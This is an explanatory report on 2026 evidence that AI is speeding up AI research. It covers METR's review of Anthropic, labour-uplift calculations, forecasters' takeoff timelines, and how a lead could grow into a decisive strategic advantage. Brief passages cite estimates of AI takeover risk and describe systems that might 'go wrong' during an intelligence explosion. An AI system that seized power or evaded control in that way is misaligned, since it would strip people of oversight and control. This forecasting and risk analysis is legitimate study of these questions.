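The investigation also showed that a company's public summary can differ from its private assessment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this claim because its most concrete tests were no longer showing improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up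 factor of 1.97 using one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold at that level. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judges that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

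### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled overall progress, labour uplift at Anthropic must be much larger than two, perhaps about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

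Better methods and larger training runs both make models more capable. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so, on this argument, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If each used to provide half of the progress, methods must now provide three times as much as before for the total to double. If methods used to provide two-thirds, they need to provide only 2.5 times as much. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

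This step assumes that each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) adds the same number of points to capability scores. If Anthropic has become better at training the particular skills its index measures, scores could rise twice as fast without methods in general improving three times as fast.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, the labour uplift must then be four to nine times. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the range is about 3.5 to 7. With the weight of one-third that Ho and Whitfill used, the range is 8 to 27.

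The table applies both steps to different overall speed-ups, assuming that methods used to provide half of all progress.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift if labour's weight is 1/2 | Labour uplift if labour's weight is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 | 125 |

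If labour and compute are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which is not enough to make methods improve three times as fast. Anyone who accepts that AI has doubled overall progress should therefore doubt that compute limits research this severely, or think that AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

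The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Suppose better methods used to triple algorithmic efficiency every year, but for the past six months they have improved twice as fast. Efficiency is now 1.7 times what it would have been at the old pace. If r is 1, progress at any given pace now takes 1.7 times as much research effort as it otherwise would. If labour's weight is one-half and compute hasn't grown any faster, this requires three times as much labour, so the uplift needed to keep methods improving at twice the old pace has risen from 4 to 12. If r is 2, it has risen only to about 7.

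Cotra settles on an uplift of about ten but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. An uplift of ten means researchers would do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and typing. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some of their effort would be duplicated.

Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold productivity gain when they estimated that the loop fell short of their threshold of 15 per cent per index point. A tenfold gain could bring it much closer. But the tenfold figure is not established, because reasonable changes to the assumptions behind it give answers from below three to well above twenty. The calculation gives much better support for the weaker claim that labour uplift is larger than the speed-up in overall progress.

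Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models give them about a twelvefold uplift. There are good reasons to discount such reports. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. METR (2026) later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The real gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed many of the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI.

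Survey answers also depend on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was very unlikely that AI had sped up everything employees do even fourfold. Seven months of better models could have changed that, but the match between twelve and ten may be partly luck.

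The code figures provide a rough check. If Kwa's labour uplift of 2.8 in the second quarter was right, Cotra's first two steps imply that overall progress was only about 1.3 times as fast then, assuming half of progress used to come from methods. Labour uplift would have had to rise very rapidly to reach ten by October. This could have happened, since Kwa counted only help with coding and Anthropic's models kept improving.

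### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a test of real work

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment.

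This is the clearest evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its progress. It is therefore risky to assume that the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's acceleration could still be real, since the companies use different models and may organise their work differently.

Google DeepMind's position may also have changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October finding deserves more weight because the company supported it with measurements. But both statements could be true if AI's contribution was new, or if it helped the company release models sooner without yet changing the trend in its index.

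OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark questions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

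A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss easily, and it comes from a second leading company. It doesn't mean that OpenAI's overall progress is seven times as fast, because the same fall in loss can bring different gains in useful abilities. The loss record also doesn't show what caused the change. Either AI systems or people could have found better methods, and OpenAI could have used more compute or training data that better matched its code. To credit AI, OpenAI would need to show which improvements depended on it and how long they would have taken without it.

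In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether newer models can do the less tidy parts of research. Its staff gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against this standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

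In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar failures in older models. In the new test, models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder to teach models judgement by training them on AI reviewers' verdicts. The results were generally poor, with one exception: two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

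These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can speed up without handing whole projects to AI. But the failures cast doubt on whether Anthropic is already close to the full automation assumed in the calculations of r.

### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

The lower figure of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic doubled its pace, though a doubling at one company would matter even if no other company had matched it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration only corrects for that.

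Benchmark scores can also overstate or understate progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. The paper discusses only Mythos Preview, but the concern applies to any index that a company builds for itself. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models answer nearly every question correctly, scores can hardly rise even if the models keep improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

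Revenue doesn't show the same change. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. Revenue depends on prices, sales and chip supply as well as on the AI's ability, so this is only weak evidence against an acceleration in research.

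Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a company whose AI is speeding up its own development. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published its unaudited June figures days after filing to go public. But Anthropic also had reasons to play down a speed-up. A twofold speed-up would cross a threshold in its safety policy and strengthen calls for regulation. Its public statement in August was more cautious than its private one, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress investors.

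METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The result surprised some experts who follow the question closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

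The most serious doubt is whether AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures that seemed to begin with the release of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and people invented them without much help from AI. A similar human discovery in late 2025 could have produced another burst of progress. Epoch AI also cautioned that AI may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

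Companies have also been moving compute into reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. Mythos Preview's jump may also be partly due to its larger size. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against both explanations, but most of the evidence that could rule them out is redacted.

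### One speed-up or a compounding one

A single improvement in AI tools could make progress 1.7 times as fast without speeding it up any further after that. The index would then rise more steeply than before, but in a straight line. If the gains compound, the line would keep getting steeper, because each better model would speed up work on the next. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to check whether the speed-up due to AI keeps growing from one period to the next, after allowing for growth in compute and staff.

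Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI had sped up progress to 1.2 times its normal rate by May 2026 and 1.7 times by November. If the speed-up grew by the same factor again, it would reach about 2.4 by May 2027. A figure still near 1.7 would be evidence against that kind of compounding, and a fall towards 1.2 would suggest that the rise had a temporary cause. Their model usually gives a figure below 1.2 for May 2026, so assuming 1.2 makes its forecast slower.

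AI could keep becoming more useful even if the speed-up held steady at 1.7. By Cotra's reasoning, labour uplift must keep rising just to maintain the faster pace, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Researchers could therefore report ever larger gains while overall progress stayed at the same rate, so measurements of labour uplift alone can't show that the loop is accelerating.

A repeat of METR's published analysis might not be precise enough to show whether the acceleration has begun to compound. Its interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both a speed-up that stays at 1.7 and one that reaches 2.4. Anthropic has also delayed its next main training run until January 2027, so there may be fewer new models to compare by May. The best test would be for METR to return with the same access and estimate algorithmic progress over equal periods, including on tasks that the current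 benchmarks miss. METR has already seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, and if the company published the older ones once they had lost their commercial value, outsiders could check for compounding too.

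## How fast forecasters expect takeoff to be

A forecast such as "superintelligence before 2029" combines a guess about when takeoff begins with a guess about how long it lasts.

Forecasters also count towards different milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things that people mean by AI "timelines", including the time until people drop out of AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses these milestones:

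- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is close to full automation of AI research.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

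*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives separate estimates of when takeoff will start and how long it will last, measured from full coding automation to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo expected takeoff to start in 2029 and last about one year. Eli Lifland expected it to start in the early 2030s and last about two years.

### From a measured speed-up to a date

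The group's simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports Kokotajlo's central estimate, in August 2026, that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast. Kokotajlo also estimated that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

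The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting in November 2026 with the tenfold labour uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic, the same method gives April 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) derives an uplift of 1.3 from a survey at OpenAI, and with that figure the method gives May 2029. The comparison is rough because both figures describe research work in general, not only coding.

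The group's full model has 33 parameters and simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues used METR's largely redacted assessment of Anthropic to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In November 2026, they kept only the simulated futures that matched this estimate. The median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027.

That date is based on unusual runs of the model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4 per cent of runs had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler methods.

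| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

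Research taste is skill at choosing experiments. Under the model's assumptions, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations, measured across human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. That is the gap between an average researcher and about the best in 740. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would close that gap in six months, so AI that matched a median researcher in September 2026 would reach the one-in-740 level by March 2027. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked taste more than any other skill, and nobody has shown that AI's taste improves this steadily.

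The methods agree fairly well, but nearly all of them rely on about a year of data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts much earlier. Kokotajlo, who had expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, previously gave even odds of one before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. So in many of the scenarios they consider, top-expert-dominating AI arrives less than a year after the superhuman AI researcher. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

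### Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow takeoff, now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Patel describes this superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the year at roughly 10 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went at full speed.

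Later that month, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier helped estimate r for chess engines (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil said 10 to 20 per cent in the conversation, though Patel gives his figure as about 20 per cent.

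Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that the software loop would produce ten years of progress in about six months with fixed chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He expects present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly along the way. The chance of both steps happening can exceed 50 per cent only if each step is likely. For example, if automation in time had an 80 per cent chance and a large acceleration after it had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of both would be 56 per cent.

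Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is consistent with a 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029 if the software loop either speeds up soon or stalls, leaving progress to depend on slower growth in chips and data. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. They agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even the lower one makes a serious plan necessary.

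The forecasters with short timelines did not reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. Kokotajlo chose the five-month doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year, and thanks all three for comments or help.

### Interviews with AI researchers

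For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a wider group of 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, whom they found through publications, conference workshops and personal contacts. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

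Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion, what milestones might reveal one, whether companies would release such systems, and how to reduce the risks.

Participants mostly agreed on the early stages. Seventeen described AI that first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected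 the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. The company researchers discussed automation regularly at work, and their leaders encouraged these discussions. One PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

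Participants offered several explanations for this divide. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Company researchers also said that firm believers often leave academia to join them, while more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Company researchers' greater confidence may therefore reflect better information, selection, commercial incentives or a mixture.

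The sample was small and not random, so the counts don't show how common each view is in the field. The planned questions didn't ask for probabilities, and the interviews took place about a year before METR's work at Anthropic. The interviews are more useful for showing where researchers disagree than for predicting a date.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

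Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent in August. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, but many were specific enough for others to check.

- The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score was 74.5 per cent.
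- It had OpenAI earning revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about $20 billion.
- It described AI assistants that could order food but struggled to find many users, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Both descriptions were fairly accurate.
- It overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because the authors had overestimated the effect at the start of 2025.

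At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the one-year takeoff it describes would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This prediction had lagged in February but was now further ahead than any other, a change based largely on METR's assessment.

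The group's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. The ranges are more informative than the medians. In August, Lifland gave an 80 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

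AI 2027's good record on 2025 doesn't test its central claim, since the takeoff it describes was not due to start by December 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) made a wider comparison, scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a slowdown, but they provide little evidence about whether progress will accelerate once AI does the research.

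Christiano's 2018 case for slow takeoff is harder to score. Christiano argued that AI able to raise economic growth to perhaps 50 per cent a year would arrive years before much more powerful AI. World output would therefore double over four years before it ever doubled in a single year. In a later online exchange, Christiano gave this about a 70 per cent chance and Kokotajlo about 30 per cent.

Historical growth mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts found that world output has apparently never doubled in a given period without first doubling over a period four times as long, except before 3000 BC. But nothing like the four-year doubling has begun, and most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite saw no effect of AI on their firms' productivity. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, as Christiano now thinks possible, it would come without the years of very fast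 growth he expected first. Takeoff could still count as slow under the formal test, because even a superintelligence might need years to build the factories and power stations for a one-year doubling.

### Why some forecasters moved little

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later decided that people were revising their views too quickly. One reason was that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic's experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

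Tadepalli also doubts the reports of very large labour uplifts. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of them to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its compute. Tadepalli converts this into a labour uplift of 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

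This comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 itself provided, so 1.3 understates AI's whole contribution, and Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is probably higher. Taken at face value, Tadepalli's two effects together explain a speed-up of about 1.4, which is within the range that would not surprise METR but well below its central estimate of two.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. If each company sped up once for the same reason, Anthropic may only have been later to a gain OpenAI had already made, and coding agents need not have caused its speedup. That would remove much of the reason to expect further acceleration. It wouldn't fully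 restore the old dates, though, because the research-taste extrapolation depends only on the faster pace continuing, and it still gives 2027.

Google DeepMind's recent models also fit poorly with the view that whoever has the best internal AI pulls ahead. Tadepalli notes that the company's public models were competitive again by late November, after being far behind six months earlier. Its rivals' lead in internal AI evidently hadn't stopped it from catching up.

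Some longer forecasts made before METR's assessment are still relevant. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It criticises the AI Futures model because changing one parameter, which governs whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of coding automation from 2028 to 2049. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, which gave dates similar to those from the original method.

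### The assumptions that matter most

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made in | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | November 2026 | AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Above 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 | November 2026 | Automated research accelerates sharply |
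| Christiano, in Patel | About 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year | November 2026 | Developers don't slow down |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% | November 2026 | Small changes in acceleration shift dates a lot |
| METR | 99% of AI research automated around 2032 | February 2026 | A simple model captures the main trends |
| Erdil, in Patel | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation by 2040 (median) | November 2026 | The software loop probably fizzles |
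| Tadepalli | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely | November 2026 | Experiment compute explains much of the speed-up |
| Naam | No sudden explosion soon | September 2026 | The loop is 5–10 times too weak |

Much of the disagreement about when takeoff will begin is about what caused Anthropic's faster progress. If AI caused it, research is probably closer to full automation than most people thought. If the cause was more experiment compute or a late gain from reasoning models, the older forecasts, which gave later dates, are more credible.

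The length of takeoff depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating after AI research is automated, with compute held fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a separate question from when automation will arrive, and updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards continued acceleration. Davidson now thinks that better models add much more research labour than expected. A doubling of the pace of progress shows that compute doesn't block nearly all gains from labour, but it doesn't test whether compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson says that whether progress keeps accelerating "could still go either way", though automated research would make progress much faster even without further acceleration.

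Forecasters also disagree about how quickly skill at AI research would turn into skill at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment doesn't address this, because it measured only AI research. *AI Takeoff*, a post by ronbodkin (2026) on the forum LessWrong, tests a related assumption in a variant of the AI Futures model. The variant divides research taste into choosing small experiments whose gains survive at full scale and judging whether a measured gain has any real value. AI can practise the first with quick feedback, but the second is hard to check and may need experience in the outside world.

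If both improve at the AI Futures model's rate of three standard deviations a year, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If judgement of real value improves at only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029. That is still more than a decade before Erdil's median for full automation, because this variant of the model lets faster research compound. A forecast like Erdil's therefore requires a weak software loop as well as slow progress in judgement.

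## How a lead in AI could become power over others

If a takeoff moved every company and country forward together, it would change the world without putting any of them in charge of the rest. To dominate the others, one project would have to get well ahead, stay ahead long enough to use its lead, and turn that lead into power they couldn't resist.

### One project or many traders

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project would pull far ahead of the others on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected a local takeoff, in which a single project would build an AI able to improve its own design, and within weeks or even hours that AI would be far ahead of everything else. One precedent he cited was human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet only humans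 build rockets. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability.

Hanson, an economist, also thought growth could speed up a great deal, but expected the gains to spread across many people and firms that trade ideas. He imagined a company called UberTool that stops selling its tools and uses them only to make better tools, hoping to overtake the world. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s, when his team used its own software to improve its work. The team invented the computer mouse and much else, but other people then copied the inventions.

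They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. If most of it comes from a few deep insights about design, one team could find them and get far ahead of everyone else. But if it comes from a vast number of small pieces of knowledge, no team can produce them all, and a team that trades knowledge with others will do better than one that keeps its knowledge secret. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs would find it hard to exchange these pieces of knowledge.

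So far, events look more like Hanson's picture. Frontier models took enormous amounts of data, thousands of researchers and billions of dollars' worth of chips, and several companies are close to the frontier. Different designs are less of a barrier than Yudkowsky expected, since one model can learn from another's outputs. But Yudkowsky expected the jump to come once AI did the research itself. That hasn't happened yet, so today's close competition is only weak evidence about what would happen then.

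Yudkowsky still expects a jump. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he co-wrote, argues that human-level AI is likely to lead quickly to AI that substantially surpasses people in economic, scientific and military ability. It cites the board game Go, where AI went in one year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. But a Go program can play itself millions of times without waiting for anything in the outside world, and few routes to military power avoid such waits.

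### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose that two projects follow the same path three months apart, and that a project's progress becomes ten times as fast once it has fully automated its research. When the leader reaches that point, it is three months of progress ahead. Over the next three months, it makes thirty months of progress at the old pace while the follower makes three, so the gap grows to thirty months. The gap stops growing when the follower also automates its research and speeds up.

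Thirty months of progress at the old pace would cover most of the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. At twice the old pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals only six months of progress at the old pace.

The gap keeps growing if the follower has fewer chips. With a third as many AI researchers as the leader, and λ at 0.6, the follower would speed up about fivefold instead of tenfold. After a year of acceleration, the leader would be ahead by about six years of progress at the old pace.

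A lead like this is large but may not last. If the two projects have equal resources and the leader stops, because it has reached a ceiling or wants to check that its systems are safe, the follower catches up in three months. Construction doesn't speed up with research, so in three months the leader could do thirty months' worth of AI research but only about three months' worth of building. A short lead is therefore worth much more in areas where most of the work is thinking.

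### What narrows a lead

Methods reach competitors when researchers publish papers or change employers, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps them. Companies can slow this down by publishing less, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower copy abilities without knowing how the leader produced them. It only works if the follower can get those outputs. A leader could keep its best model to itself, but would then give up the revenue that pays for its chips. An intelligence explosion might change that trade-off, because a model that speeds up research tenfold could be worth more to the company as a research tool than as a product.

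Theft could close the whole gap at once. One fear discussed in Patel's interview with Christiano is that China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. It would also fall behind again quickly, because if progress were ten times faster than before, a month-old model would be behind by what used to be ten months of progress.

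Developers also narrow the gap on purpose by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which developers cannot recall once released. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats the time before open models catch up as a preparation period, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses.

The size of the gap depends on who measures it and how. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed models by about four months, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on private tests than on public ones. The private tests are probably the better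 guide, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen.

In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that open models had cut their lag behind the frontier from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, a separate analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at 6–7 months.

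| Comparison | Gap | Same gap at ten times the old pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4–14) | 5.8 years (3.3–11.7) | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, overall index | 4 months | 3.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | 3.3–5 years | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 6.7–8.3 years | *How far behind are open models?* |
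| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | 3.3–5.8 years | The Decoder |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 5–5.8 years | Epoch AI |

The third column assumes that the lag stays constant in calendar time. It could lengthen if leaders stopped selling their best models, or shrink if followers stole them.

Falling costs also give more people access to AI's abilities. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if running costs fall fourfold a year, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today will need about $250,000 in six years. They make an exception for adversarial situations, where people may need the best model. A cheap year-old model, for example, would do little to protect a hospital against an attacker using the latest one.

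### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Somebody could have such a lead and never use it.

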